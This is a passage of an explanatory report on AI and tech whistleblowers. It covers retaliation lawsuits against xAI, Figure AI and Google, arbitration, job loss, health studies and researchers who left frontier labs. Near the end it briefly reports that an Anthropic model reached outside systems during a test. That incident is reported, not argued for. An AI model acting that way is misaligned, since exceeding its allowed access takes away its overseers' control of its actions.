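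Kim may find it hardest to show that he reported a violation of law. His lawyers seem to have anticipated this, arguing that he believed xAI's conduct broke laws on weapons, consumer protection and the internet, and that its neglect of safety "virtually guaranteed" unlawful acts. xAI could answer that predicting unlawful acts is not the same as reporting a violation. A more concrete allegation is that Ba misrepresented a coding model in August 2025 to avoid testing required by EU rules, until Elon Musk, who controls both companies, intervened. If Kim reported that at the time, his report would fit section 1102.5 more easily than a warning about what Grok might do.

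The complaint portrays Musk unusually favourably. Kim says that Musk expected the company to obey the law and test its models properly, and that Ba ignored him. This helps Kim present his warnings as support for company policy, but xAI could argue in its defence that its most senior leader welcomed safety work and that Kim's conflict with Ba was about something else.

Kim says he took several of his concerns to Dan Hendrycks, then xAI's safety adviser, who could therefore be an important witness. But Hendrycks founded the organisation Kim now leads, so xAI's lawyers could easily question his independence as a witness.

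Kim is seeking compensation and punitive damages. *Former xAI Engineer Sues After Being Fired for Raising Grok Safety Concerns* reports his claim that he lost equity when xAI dismissed him. His lawyers filed the case three days before SpaceX's stock market flotation, which was then expected to be the largest ever. The timing may have given the company a reason to settle quickly, but there has been no report that it did.

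### Robert Gruendel's lawsuit against Figure AI

Gruendel, the former head of product safety at Figure AI, which makes humanoid robots, sued the company in federal court in California on 21 November 2025. According to Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025), he alleges that Figure fired him days after he raised safety concerns with its executives, and that it had rejected several of his proposals because it wanted to bring a robot to market quickly.

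His best-known allegation is that he told executives the robots "were powerful enough to fracture a human skull" (Ngo, 2025, *Engineer says he was fired after warning Figure AI’s robot could fracture*). Engineers can measure force, so this warning should be easier to test in court than a forecast about an AI system's future behaviour. But the danger may not have been unlawful, since a powerful machine may be legal if the company keeps people away from it.

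Figure denies Gruendel's claims and says it dismissed him for poor performance, according to a summary by Allmind. Gruendel says the company had earlier cited a change in business direction. Proving that Figure changed its explanation would help his case. Figure's best evidence would be poor performance reviews from before his complaints.

Gruendel also raises the possibility that Figure misled investors, who valued it at $39 billion two months before he sued. This helps him legally because deceiving investors is plainly illegal, while selling a robot that might hurt someone may not be. No ruling on the merits of his claims has become public.

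### Satrajit Chatterjee's lawsuit against Google

In 2021, Google researchers reported in the journal *Nature* that an AI system could match or beat human engineers at arranging the components of computer chips. Chatterjee, an AI researcher at Google, led a group that questioned the result, but Google declined to publish their paper. The company dismissed him in March 2022.

He sued in Santa Clara County later that year. He alleges that Google fired him for objecting to what he suspected was fraud, including exaggerated claims about the system to a potential customer. Google has said it dismissed him "with cause". It stands by the *Nature* paper and says the rebuttal did not meet its standards for publication.

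Chatterjee could win even if he was wrong about the chip system, provided that he had reasonable cause to suspect a violation and that his complaint contributed to his dismissal. Whether or not he was right, he could lose if Google proved that it would have fired him anyway. No verdict has been widely reported, and it is unclear from public accounts whether the case is still active or ended privately.

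### The lawsuits against Mayo Clinic and Wisk

Two lawsuits from 2026 involve employers that use AI in medicine and aviation. In the medical case, Traci Tamiko Eto was director of research operations at Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group. She alleges that it fired her after she warned that AI systems were endangering patient privacy, data integrity and compliance with research rules, according to the OECD's *Mayo Clinic Sued for Retaliation After AI Compliance Whistleblower Raises Patient Safety*.

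Briahna O'Neill was a software manager at Wisk Aero, a Boeing subsidiary developing a pilotless air taxi. She alleges that executives wanted to cut testing of flight-critical software to meet deadlines and that Wisk fired her for objecting. OECD's *Whistleblower Sues Boeing's Wisk Over Rushed AI Air Taxi Software Testing* describes the tests as required by the Federal Aviation Administration, the US aviation regulator.

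The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, tracks reported harms from AI and classifies Eto's case as an "AI incident". The classification relies on her allegations and the existence of the lawsuit, so it does not confirm what she says. Public accounts of these two cases are much less detailed than accounts of Kim's, and neither employer's defence has received much attention.

Both women may nevertheless have an easier legal argument than many people at frontier AI companies. They say they reported breaches of existing federal requirements, so they do not have to persuade a court that reporting a lawful but dangerous AI system deserves the same protection. Hospitals and aircraft makers had detailed safety rules long before they used AI, while developers of general chatbots had very few.

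### Money, reinstatement and time

| Person and employer | Claim filed | Employer's explanation | Latest publicly known result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krupski, Tesla | Retaliation claim heard in October 2024 | Called him a disgruntled former employee | Won damages and costs in 2024, and further costs on appeal |
| Chatterjee, Google | 2022 | Dismissed "with cause" | No reported verdict |
| Gruendel, Figure AI | 21 November 2025 | Poor performance | No reported verdict |
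| Kim, xAI and SpaceX | 9 June 2026 | None widely reported | No reported ruling |
| Eto, Mayo Clinic | 2026 | None widely reported | No reported ruling |
| O'Neill, Wisk | 2026 | None widely reported | No reported ruling |

Krupski is the only one of the six known to have won an award, and 150,000 kroner is the only known sum meant for the whistleblower rather than the lawyers. None of the six is known to have got their job back. Former content moderators in Kenya have also sued, but under different laws and after different working conditions.

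In the one successful claim, Krupski waited three years from his dismissal for the ruling on retaliation, and another year for the appeal decision on costs. In early December 2026, Kim's case was less than six months old and Gruendel's was just over a year old, so it was too early to count either as a failure. By then, more than four and a half years had passed since Chatterjee's dismissal.

A worker needs money to live on while a retaliation case continues. California lets a court order the employer to pay a successful whistleblower's legal fees, which may persuade a lawyer to take the case without payment in advance, but this doesn't cover the worker's rent in the meantime. Reinstatement also becomes less attractive with time, because the project may have ended and the worker may not want to return to the same managers.

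A whistleblower who hasn't sued may still dispute the employer's account. Workers generally have three years to sue under section 1102.5, so Korbak, Balesni and Jasmine Wang would have until about October 2029. They might reasonably want to find a new job before suing, or doubt that a court would protect their contact with outside evaluators.

### Arbitration and settlements

Some claims go to private arbitration instead of public court. On 30 April 2025, a Los Angeles judge tentatively sent pay discrimination claims by SpaceX employees to arbitration, according to Daily Journal's *SpaceX wins tentative ruling to send pay bias claims to arbitration* (2025). The employees wanted to bring a joint case, but the ruling would have made them pursue their claims individually.

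The company lost a similar argument in January 2026, when a federal court let a security manager pursue her claims of harassment, discrimination and retaliation there rather than in arbitration, as Bloomberg Law's *Case* (2026) reports. Federal law allows people who allege sexual harassment to avoid arbitration clauses they signed before the dispute, and the court found her other claims too closely connected to the harassment claim to separate.

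That exception would not help a worker whose only complaint was about AI safety. Whether Kim signed an arbitration agreement with xAI is not publicly known. If he did, the company could ask the judge to send his case to an arbitrator, and the public might never see the evidence about his dismissal. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would prevent this in the cases it covers, which may be as important as its double back pay.

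Settlements also hide results, because the company typically pays without admitting wrongdoing and both sides agree to keep the amount secret. Employers have most reason to settle when the worker's evidence is strong, so public verdicts may understate what whistleblowers receive. They may also overstate it, because a worker who has run out of money may accept very little.

A settlement can also leave the worker with a new promise not to criticise the company. California forbids settlement terms that hide the facts of workplace harassment or discrimination alleged in a lawsuit, but the rule does not cover AI safety. A settlement cannot stop someone from reporting a suspected crime or securities violation to the authorities, but it may stop them from telling the public what they know about a dangerous model.

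## Difficulty finding work, lost income and health

A court award or settlement usually comes years after a whistleblower's salary stops, so most who leave a company need another job long before they know whether they have won. Some say they then could not find work in their field, which can happen even if employers have not agreed to blacklist them.

Few AI researchers have described looking for work after whistleblowing. Most of the people who have described it in detail worked in social media, and the best-documented case of long unemployment involves a car company.

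### Yaël Eisenstat's four-year search

Eisenstat, a former diplomat and intelligence officer, was Facebook's head of election integrity for political advertising in 2018. In a 2019 newspaper article, she accused the company of letting political operatives use its ad-targeting tools to mislead the public. Meta has argued that its policies were meant to avoid censoring political speech. The dispute was about advertising on a social network, not AI models.

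News Express' *She blew the whistle at Meta. Then her career fell apart* describes Eisenstat's difficulty finding work after Facebook. Eisenstat says former colleagues gossiped about her, and senior managers would interview her and then stop replying. She lived on consulting work and took four years to find a full-time job as demanding as the one at Facebook. One institution spent months recruiting her for a leadership role, then told her it would not hire her. The same day, it announced a major donation from the philanthropic organisation of Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, and his wife, Priscilla Chan.

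Eisenstat said she knew "in my gut" that she had been blacklisted, but she also said she never thought Zuckerberg was deliberately blocking her. Nobody gave her a reason. A large donation usually takes months to arrange, so the institution was probably recruiting her while it was arranging the donation. It may have dropped her to avoid embarrassment, or it may have preferred another candidate.

The length of the search is better evidence of stigma than that one rejection. A weak job market doesn't explain it well, because most of the technology industry's mass layoffs came towards the end of those four years or later. But leadership jobs in technology policy are always scarce, so finding one can take a long time even without stigma.

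Yaël Eisenstat eventually found senior work. According to Just Security's page on her, she became a vice-president of the Anti-Defamation League, an American group that campaigns against antisemitism, and then a director at the Cybersafety Research Center at New York University. Both jobs were outside the technology industry but dealt with the effects of its companies.

### How a field can close without a blacklist

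The small number of employers matters most when their decisions are linked. Suppose five AI companies could use a researcher's skills, and each has a 70 per cent chance of rejecting her because of her past. The 70 per cent is invented, since nobody has measured how often AI companies reject applicants for this reason. If the companies decide independently, the chance that all five reject her is about 17 per cent. With 20 companies, it would be less than 0.1 per cent. But managers at five competing AI companies know one another and hear the same stories, so their decisions won't be independent, and the real risk is probably higher than 17 per cent.

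Stories about whistleblowers can spread through informal references. The main evidence on blacklisting comes from a survey by two business school professors, Kenny and Fotaki, in *Post-disclosure Survival Strategies*. Of the 77 whistleblowers who answered a question about it, 64 per cent said they had been formally blacklisted and had seen written proof, 21 per cent said it had happened informally, by word of mouth, and 29 per cent said it had not happened. These figures add up to more than 100 per cent, so some people presumably reported both kinds. It is surprising that so many reported seeing written proof, since employers have good reason not to put blacklisting in writing. The answers were self-reported, and most respondents did not work in technology.

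A web search can hurt a fired researcher's job prospects in the same way as a bad reference, because an employer may find the company's accusation before the researcher's reply. The closest experimental evidence is from Hersch and Viscusi's *Employment Harm from Disclosure of Investigations of Workplace Misconduct and Sexual Harassment*, which asked a large, nationally representative sample about job applicants whom a previous employer had investigated. Many participants opposed calling such applicants back, even when the investigation had found no misconduct. The experiment wasn't about whistleblowers, but it is relevant to anyone whose company has publicly accused them of mishandling information, as OpenAI did with Korbak, Balesni and Wang.

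The old employer's reputation can also count against an applicant. Brittany Kaiser helped expose Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that exploited Facebook users' data. In The Tech Worker Handbook's *The Outcome*, she points out that when whistleblowers damage a company's reputation, that company stays on their CV. This is probably a smaller problem for people leaving frontier AI companies, whose names still impress other employers.

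Employers may also doubt that a whistleblower will keep company secrets. *Whistle-Blowing and the Incentive to Hire* (De Mot and Mungan, 2018) presents a theoretical model in which some employers choose between applicants by how likely they are to blow the whistle rather than how productive they are. The model explains why a company might rationally do this, but not how many companies do. A frontier AI company with valuable trade secrets has a legitimate reason to want discreet employees, but a company hiding misconduct could give the same reason.

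An open lawsuit also makes it harder to find work, because the worker has to make time for hearings and documents, and a new employer may fear being drawn into the dispute. Wynn-Williams alleges that Meta monitored her associations as well as her speech, according to Engadget's *'Careless People' author accuses Meta of 'punishing' whistleblower*. If that is true, it could make people wary of working with her, though this is an inference. No study has separated the effect of a lawsuit from the effect of the warning that led to it.

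Moving to a university may not help if the same companies, or their founders, fund the research. Joan Donovan, who studied online misinformation at Harvard, says the university closed her project after the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative made a large donation for a new institute on natural and artificial intelligence. According to Columbia Journalism Review, a spokesperson for the donor said it had "no involvement in Dr. Donovan's departure". Harvard has also denied that donors interfered. Donovan was an outside critic of Facebook, not an internal whistleblower. Her account and Eisenstat's both depend on timing, and neither woman has produced a message from a donor asking for her removal.

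AI researchers who criticise a company could also lose access to computing power. Experiments on the largest models require either enormous computing resources or a company's permission to use its systems, so a company could hinder a critic's research without opposing the critic's appointment. There is no well-known case in which a company has cut off an AI whistleblower's computing power in retaliation.

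### An experiment on hiring former whistleblowers

In the most direct test of employers' attitudes, Braun, Fisher and colleagues (2021), in *Stuck between a Rock and a Hard Place*, asked accounting professionals to assess a strong job candidate, then told them the candidate had been a whistleblower and asked them to assess the candidate again. The participants became less willing to recommend the candidate.

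The participants had the most negative view of the candidate who had discovered wrongdoing and told nobody inside the company. Among candidates who had told a superior who did nothing, they preferred one who then went outside the company to one who let the matter drop.

This is encouraging about accountants' values, but it may not help a whistleblower get a job. An employer can easily find out that one candidate spoke to a newspaper, but will almost never find out that another saw the same fraud and kept quiet. The silent candidate therefore looks like someone with no history at all, which the experiment suggests is the best position to be in.

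The participants were accountants, whose profession expects them to report fraud. Recruiters at an AI company might be less forgiving of someone who disclosed a lawful but dangerous practice, particularly if the disclosure involved confidential research. The personal accounts can't show whether this is so, but a comparable experiment with recruiters at AI companies would, and it would be fairly cheap to run.

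American law offers little help to whistleblowers who are turned down for jobs. *Whistleblowers Need Not Apply* (Eisenstadt and Pacella, 2018) compares whistleblower statutes with civil rights laws. The laws against discrimination by race, sex, age and disability expressly protect job applicants. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the Dodd-Frank Act and the False Claims Act, which deals with fraud against the government, have no comparable protection for applicants who blew the whistle in the past. A company can therefore often refuse to hire an accountant for having reported fraud at a previous employer, even though that employer may have broken the law by firing the accountant for the same report.

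### Social media whistleblowers who lost work or income

Arturo Béjar, an engineer and former Meta consultant, warned Zuckerberg and other executives about young people's bad experiences on Instagram, and later testified to Congress. A year after going public, he advertised for new engineering and policy clients. Nobody asked for his services, which he told reporters had never happened before. He was still living off savings from his time at Meta and worrying about two children's college fees.

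Béjar testified in November 2023, so he was also looking for clients during a slump. The technology industry has cut more than half a million jobs since 2023, and between 2023 and 2025 advertisements for jobs such as software developer fell more than twice as fast as those for other office jobs, according to the Daily Herald. Companies laying off engineers tend to hire fewer consultants too. The slump may not explain why someone with his experience got no replies at all, but it makes his case weaker evidence of exclusion than Eisenstat's.

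Anika Collier Navaroli, a senior policy official at Twitter, warned the company's leaders before the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021 that posts were inciting violence. She left that March, took a job at another large technology company and then moved into academia. She testified to Congress anonymously in summer 2022 and under her own name that September. In The Markup's *Whistleblowing While Black* (2024), she says she now works for "a literal fraction of what I used to make".

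Her pay is lower, but this may not be because employers rejected her, since she seems to have left the industry before she testified. The coldness of her former colleagues is better evidence of exclusion. Some supported her in private but hesitated to associate with her in public, and others told her directly that they disagreed with what she had done. She said she had not expected to be so ostracised by people who work on safety at technology companies. These people would normally recommend her for jobs.

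Sophie Zhang was a data scientist on the Facebook team that dealt with fake engagement, which is activity from accounts that misrepresent who runs them. *I tried doing everything I could within the system* (Popovich, 2021) describes how Facebook fired her and how, in September 2020, she posted an internal farewell memo about what she had found. The memo reached BuzzFeed News. Her disclosures concerned political manipulation on a social network, including by governments, rather than the behaviour of an AI model.

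A year later, Frances Haugen revealed her identity on American television and became famous within days. In an article about whose criticism of technology gets attention, The Conversationalist (2021) contrasted the two women and called Zhang "virtually unknown". Zhang's case mainly shows how unevenly attention is distributed, though it is usually told as one of a damaged career. There is no well-known account of particular employers rejecting her, so her dismissal is much better documented than any later exclusion from work.

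Fame can help a whistleblower earn a living outside the industry. Haugen wrote a book, gave paid talks and says she received many job offers, some from new social networks. Before she came forward, she had savings from working at Google and Facebook and from cryptocurrency. Someone with less money might have had to take the first job available or stay silent.

Jennifer Gibson, a lawyer who supports whistleblowers, told The Markup that women and employees of colour seem less likely to report problems, and that women may be less able to take the risk. Lawyers quoted in the article also say Black women face a harsher reaction when they speak up. Navaroli received death and rape threats and pictures of nooses. Timnit Gebru, whose case, unlike Navaroli's, concerned AI models, said she faced a campaign of racist and sexist harassment after leaving Google. These accounts come from a few people and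 their supporters, but the threats are easier to verify than an employer's motive for not calling an applicant back.

### Lukasz Krupski's years without work

Krupski's case concerned cars more than AI models. He joined Tesla in 2018. When a colleague's mistake started a fire in a car at a motor show, he pulled out the burning part with his hand. Elon Musk thanked him by email and invited suggestions. Krupski replied that there were flammable items in the service area and that fire extinguishers were missing. According to AIWI, monitoring software appeared on his work laptop a few weeks later, and Tesla moved him to a less visible job and formally sanctioned him. His doctors recommended sick leave in September 2020.

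Two years after Tesla dismissed him in December 2021, Lukasz Krupski was unemployed and had used up his savings, according to Blueprint for Free Speech's *Tesla recall vindicates whistleblower Lukasz Krupski*. In *Support Truth and Justice*, a fundraising page written after his first court victory in July 2024, Krupski said he was deeply in debt, still unemployed and struggling to pay for necessities, and asked for money to cover living costs and lawyers' fees. Despite his court awards, he was still out of work in AIWI's case study, which covers events up to the end of 2025.

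The reason he could not find work is less clear. On the fundraising page, he doesn't describe particular employers turning him down, and AIWI doesn't either. Poor health, the lawsuits and the police search of his home could each have kept him from working, even if a garage had been willing to hire him. All of these followed from his dispute with Tesla, so the dispute probably cost him years of income whether or not anyone blacklisted him.

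### Few public accounts from AI researchers

Well-known researchers who criticised frontier AI companies have said very little about being turned down for jobs. Many may have found work quickly because their skills are scarce. Others may have kept quiet because complaining publicly about a rejection would make them look even riskier to the next employer. Some may not have applied to the companies they criticised or to similar ones. The lack of complaints therefore doesn't show that AI companies are willing to hire whistleblowers.

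Some of the cases are also recent. Even if Korbak, Balesni and Wang were all looking for work in early December 2026, two months after their dismissal, that would be an ordinary gap between jobs for a senior person.

Margaux Ewen of The Signals Network, a nonprofit that supports whistleblowers in many industries, told reporters that whistleblowers often never get similar work in their industry again. Advisers like Ewen know of far more cases than journalists do. But whistleblowers who move straight to a better job have less need of a support organisation, so the people she meets are probably worse off than average.

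### Studies of jobs and income

Two research teams have measured what happens to whistleblowers' careers in other industries, and their results differ considerably. Kenny and Fotaki surveyed 92 people in 2018, after interviewing 58 whistleblowers and 17 experts. *How Costly is Whistleblowing?*, by Dey, Heese and Perez Cavazos, used the records of people who had sued companies under the False Claims Act, which lets a private person sue on the government's behalf and keep part of any money recovered.

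| | Kenny and Fotaki | Dey and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Whistleblowers studied | 92 people who left their role because they spoke up | Up to 1,168 people who filed fraud lawsuits |
| How the researchers found them | Advocacy groups, contacts and referrals | Court records |
| Time without work | 3.5 years on average for those who became unemployed, about 2 years across the whole sample | About 1 year before the next job, among 89 people with online career profiles |
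| Later work or pay | Of 60 people, 40 earned less, 9 about the same and 11 more | Next job equal or better for 52 per cent, worse for 10 per cent; 21 per cent became self-employed |

Kenny and Fotaki also give an average fall in earnings of 67 per cent, which can't be the average for all 60 people. Twenty of them reported no fall, so the other 40 would have had to lose slightly more than 100 per cent of their pay on average. The figure may describe only the 40 whose pay fell, or someone may have confused it with the share of people who lost income, also 67 per cent. The count of 40 out of 60 is safer to use.

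The estimated total cost of speaking up averaged about £217,000 a person, and about £484,000 for those who reported lost earnings. These totals include lost pay, legal fees, health care and retraining. Of the 40 people who gave their legal costs, 23 had spent more than £10,000 and two had spent more than £1 million. Twenty-nine people had tried to retrain, at an average cost of about £16,000.

How the two teams recruited people explains much of the difference. Kenny and Fotaki excluded anyone who kept the same role and recruited through groups that help whistleblowers in trouble. They suggest that their sample may understate the costs, because people with such support should be better off than those without it. That is possible, but the sample may also overstate the costs, because people whose careers recovered quickly may never have contacted these groups.

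Dey and colleagues, by contrast, probably underestimate the damage to whistleblowers' careers. They found usable profiles on a professional networking site for only 89 people, and someone who has been unemployed for years may have no profile or an old one. Many employers may also not have known about the lawsuits at first, because courts keep False Claims Act cases secret while the government investigates, sometimes for years. That secrecy doesn't protect an AI researcher whose dismissal is reported in the newspapers.

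Dey and colleagues compared whistleblowers with people who had held similar positions at the same company, estimating each person's income from the median income in their neighbourhood. One, five and ten years after filing the lawsuit, the whistleblowers' estimated annual income was 7.3 to 8.6 per cent lower, a difference of $5,500 to $6,500. The true loss could be much larger, because a whistleblower who lost half their salary but stayed in the same house would show no loss in these data.

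They found that ordinary employees suffered most of the losses, while middle and senior managers lost little. The cases of Krupski, a service engineer, and Haugen fit this pattern, though two cases are too few to establish it. The finding suggests that senior AI researchers may recover more easily than the technicians and contractors they work with.

Of the whistleblowers Dey and colleagues followed for an average of eight years, 42 per cent ended up in a different industry, so most did not. This contradicts the common claim that most whistleblowers never work in their field again, which Eisenstadt and Pacella attribute to studies. The claim rests partly on the testimony of famous whistleblowers such as Sherron Watkins, who exposed accounting problems at Enron and said in 2014 that it would be hard for her ever to work in corporate America again.

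Dey and colleagues estimate that a whistleblower under the False Claims Act could expect about $140,000 for coming forward, which would cover a loss of $6,500 a year for more than 21 years. Someone who warns about a lawful but dangerous AI model gets no such payment, because it is a share of the money recovered for the government and their warning recovers none.

Studies of AI workers could easily produce different numbers, and the wider research on whistleblowers is limited. *What Happens After Whistleblowing?* (Edirisinghe, Vleugels and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 34 studies from business and management journals. Twenty used only American participants, and 31 took only the whistleblower's perspective. Most of this research surveys people once, so it cannot show whether they recover. *Retaliation for Whistleblowing* notes that there is very little research on whistleblowers who went back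 to work after retaliation, although they are the people most able to explain how to do it.

### The unpaid work of a disclosure

Whistleblowers also lose time they could have spent earning money or looking for a job. Of the 61 people who told Kenny and Fotaki how long they had spent on their disclosure, 24 had spent more than 1,000 hours, about six months of full-time work, and two had spent more than 10,000. One interviewee, Thomas, suggested that whistleblowers can't get a job because "whistleblowing is an unpaid job". Whistleblowers had to learn employment law, find documents, brief journalists and persuade politicians, usually without pay.

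In their later journal article, *The Costs and Labour of Whistleblowing* (2023), Kenny and Fotaki build on this to argue that the people on whose behalf whistleblowers speak have a duty to protect them, because whistleblowers bear the burden of work that benefits the public. Discussions of whistleblowing usually focus instead on an employee's duty to speak up.

Kenny and Fotaki treat the figures as rough because they depend on people's memory of events that may have lasted ten years. The figures still help explain the long periods of unemployment. A person who spends every weekday on a court case has little time to apply for jobs, and the longer the gap on their CV, the harder it is to explain without mentioning the case.

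### Mental and physical health

*Mental Health Problems Among Whistleblowers* (Van der Velden, Pecoraro and colleagues, 2018) compared 27 Dutch whistleblowers with several other groups. All 27 had eventually reported misconduct outside their organisation, and most worked in the public or nonprofit sectors. The researchers matched each whistleblower with five people from a national survey by sex, age group, education and family situation.

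On a short questionnaire about general mental health, 44 per cent of the whistleblowers had severe problems, compared with about 7 per cent of the matched group, 24 per cent of cancer patients and 34 per cent of people unable to work fully because of a disability. After adjusting for age, employment and other differences, the researchers found no statistically clear difference between whistleblowers and cancer patients, but with only 27 whistleblowers, they could easily have missed a real one.

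In the same study, 85 per cent of the whistleblowers had severe symptoms of at least one of five kinds, such as anxiety, depression or sleeping problems. "Severe" here means scoring as badly as the worst fifth of the general population, so 20 per cent of ordinary people have severe symptoms of any given kind. If the five problems were unrelated, 67 per cent of ordinary people would have at least one. But they tend to occur together, so the figure to compare with 85 per cent is between 20 and 67 per cent. The whistleblowers were still clearly worse off. About half had severe depression and about half had severe sleeping problems, compared with a fifth of the general population for each.

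The sample has the usual selection problem, because the researchers invited people through two Dutch organisations that advise whistleblowers, and only 16 of the 31 invited by the first took part. They measured health only once, after the disclosure, so they could not tell how much of the difference had existed before. Other research, including *The hidden mental health burden of corruption in healthcare*, has since repeated the 85 per cent figure, which is based on these 27 people.

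Whistleblowers who spoke up before 2012 were no healthier than those who did so later, which may mean that the problems last for years. Their employment was affected somewhat less than their health. Seventeen of the 27 (63 per cent) had a paid job, compared with 76 per cent of the matched group, although more than 80 per cent said that speaking up had been very bad for their work and income. A whistleblower can therefore have a job again and still be unwell or earn much less than before.

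Two thirds of the people in Kenny and Fotaki's survey said their mental health had worsened, but 24 per cent said it had improved. Those who had made what they considered a positive career change were more than five times as likely to report an improvement. Good work may have helped them recover, or recovery may have enabled them to find it. Most respondents also said speaking up had brought them peace of mind.

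Krupski has described anxiety, depression and many sleepless nights, and has needed therapy. But in December 2023, soon after he went public, he told *The Telegraph* that his physical and mental health had improved since he decided to speak out. He was still unemployed at the time.

### The death of Suchir Balaji

Balaji left OpenAI in August 2024 after nearly four years as a researcher. That October, he told the *New York Times* that he believed the company had broken copyright law by training its models on other people's work. OpenAI says this training is lawful. He died in San Francisco in November 2024, aged 26. The city's medical examiner ruled his death a suicide, which his parents dispute. His death is not evidence of how whistleblowing affects health or how OpenAI treats its critics.

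## Whistleblowers who found other jobs in AI

Some people who speak out keep their jobs or find new ones, unlike Krupski, who ended up out of work, or Eisenstat, who searched for years. Of the seven people who signed the Right to Warn letter by name, two now work at Anthropic, two run nonprofits and one kept his job at Google DeepMind. It is unclear how the other two earn a living. Several people whom Google or OpenAI dismissed have also found good work, mostly outside the companies that train frontier models.

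### The Right to Warn signatories

William Saunders left OpenAI in February 2024 after three years as a research engineer. He gave interviews, supported new regulation and testified to a Senate subcommittee that September. AIWI now lists him at Anthropic, making him the clearest example of a signatory who publicly criticised one frontier AI company and works for another.

Daniel Ziegler also works at Anthropic, on alignment stress-testing, which means looking for ways the company's own safety methods could fail. His career is weaker evidence about the effects of speaking out. He left OpenAI in 2021, three years before the letter, and then worked at Redwood Research and METR. AIWI does not say when he joined Anthropic, so the company may have hired him before he signed.

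Jacob Hilton is executive director of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that does theoretical research on making AI systems behave as people intend. He left OpenAI in 2023 and, like Ziegler, no longer worked there when he signed the letter. Signing it did not force either of them to look for a new job.

Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's Superalignment team, resigned in May 2024 and wrote on X that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products". He joined Anthropic the same month.

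Carroll Wainwright left OpenAI's alignment team in June 2024, saying that his faith in the company's nonprofit structure had "significantly waned". According to AIWI, his LinkedIn profile lists him as a "member of technical staff" at an undisclosed organisation, starting in August 2024. AI companies commonly use that title, so he probably returned to technical work within about two months.

Ramana Kumar worked on AI safety at Google DeepMind. AIWI could not find his current job, but it found him leading Verifereum, an open-source project that uses mathematical proof to check programs on the Ethereum blockchain. He had made 842 contributions to its code. The work uses his expertise in computer-checked proofs, though he may be unpaid. There is no sign that he applied for AI jobs and failed to get them, so it would be wrong to conclude that the letter harmed his career.

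AIWI's list dates from March 2026, so any of these people could have moved since.

### Mitchell, Whittaker and Lemoine after Google

Google fired Margaret Mitchell in February 2021 after accusing her of copying confidential files. Within about six months she joined Hugging Face, where she became chief ethics scientist. Google, which she had criticised, invested in Hugging Face in 2023 with no visible effect on her job, and she still held the post in 2025. Donovan and Eisenstat, by contrast, both suspected that they had lost a post because of a donor's money.

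Meredith Whittaker says Google told her to drop her AI ethics work. Unlike most engineers, she already had another institution to go to when she left in 2019, the AI Now Institute, then based at New York University. She later advised the chair of the Federal Trade Commission on AI, and in September 2022 she became president of the foundation behind the messaging service Signal. Strictly speaking, that job is outside the AI industry, but she is still a prominent critic of AI companies.

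Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, tested LaMDA, an unreleased chatbot, for discriminatory language. After long conversations with it, he concluded that it was sentient. He told his managers, who rejected the idea, and in June 2022 he took his claim to the *Washington Post* and published an edited transcript. Google put him on paid leave, then fired him in July. It called his claims wholly unfounded and said he had repeatedly broken its rules on employment and data security.

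Most AI researchers thought Lemoine was wrong. A system trained on huge amounts of human writing will readily produce sentences about its feelings, whether or not it has any. He still counts as an AI whistleblower because he disclosed what he believed was a wrong, that Google was ignoring the wishes of a sentient being. By 2023, he was working on AI at MIMIO.ai, a small start-up that made digital personas. What he has done since is unclear. His case suggests that someone whose public claims are widely rejected, and who is fired over confidential material, can still find work in AI, though at a much smaller company.

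### Leopold Aschenbrenner's investment fund

After OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner in April 2024 for an alleged leak, he did not look for another research job. In June, he published *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays predicting that AI could match human researchers by about 2027 and warning that the leading AI companies had poor security. He then started an investment fund of the same name, which bets on companies that would gain from rapid progress in AI. Its early backers included Patrick and John Collison, the founders of the payments company Stripe.

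The *Wall Street Journal* reported in August 2025 that the fund managed more than $1.5 billion. A regulatory filing for the end of that year listed about $5.5 billion of holdings. The figures are not directly comparable, because such filings count options at the value of the underlying shares, which can make a fund look much larger than it is. Both figures are also old for a fund that was growing quickly.

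Aschenbrenner says OpenAI treated his forecast of human-level AI by 2027 or 2028 as confidential. Investors later put money into his fund largely because they found such forecasts convincing. An accusation of leaking seems to matter less to investors, who want a fund manager's judgement, than to employers with secrets to protect. The fund also gives him a financial interest in the rapid progress he warned about, which is a reason to treat his later predictions with some caution.

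### Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic

News of Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic spread widely in September 2026, when he was 27. He was a researcher working on pretraining, the first stage of building a model, in which it learns from large amounts of text, images and code. ABC News' *Former Anthropic, OpenAI employee sounds alarm over AI development pace* (2026) incorrectly calls him a former safety researcher. He had joined OpenAI in 2023 and moved to Anthropic in May 2026, partly because he thought it was more open about the dangers of AI.

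The break-in at Hugging Face and similar incidents at Anthropic changed Jacob Coxon's mind. He raised his concerns with his managers and considered moving to safety work, but decided that even this "felt like being complicit in the race", according to *Who is Jacob Coxon, the ex-Anthropic researcher warning AI could kill us* (2026), a summary of a *Wall Street Journal* profile. He announced his resignation on an X account with fewer than a hundred followers. MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) dates the post to 8 September, though other reports put it a day earlier or later.

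*Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) quotes a post in which Coxon wrote of OpenAI and Anthropic that "neither company is acting responsibly." He thought that OpenAI's staff had not grasped how much was at stake, and that Anthropic's staff had but were racing anyway because they didn't trust any rival to be as careful. The post soon had more than 115 million views.

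Coxon rejects the label "whistleblower" because he says he only repeated in public what researchers say in private. This section includes him because he resigned with a public warning, though he did not disclose any specific wrongdoing. He told Mills (2026), for *Scoop*, that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep ahead of competitors. He feared the pressure to race would make it do so later.

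Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his equity there would have vested. He therefore gave up equity, as the headline on Mills's article says, but he had not yet earned it, whereas Kokotajlo risked shares he already owned. Leaving may still have cost Coxon a lot of money, since Anthropic was preparing a stock market flotation that could have valued it at close to $2 trillion. He kept his equity in OpenAI, which gave him some money to fall back on and a financial interest in one of the companies he was criticising.

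Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he agreed with Coxon more than he disagreed. Within days, he published an essay calling for slower development, and Sam Altman said he agreed with it. *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a surge of public attention to AI risk after the resignation, which the executives' statements increased. Coxon's post was probably one cause among several. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the next day, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, in which one of its models had reached outside systems during a test.

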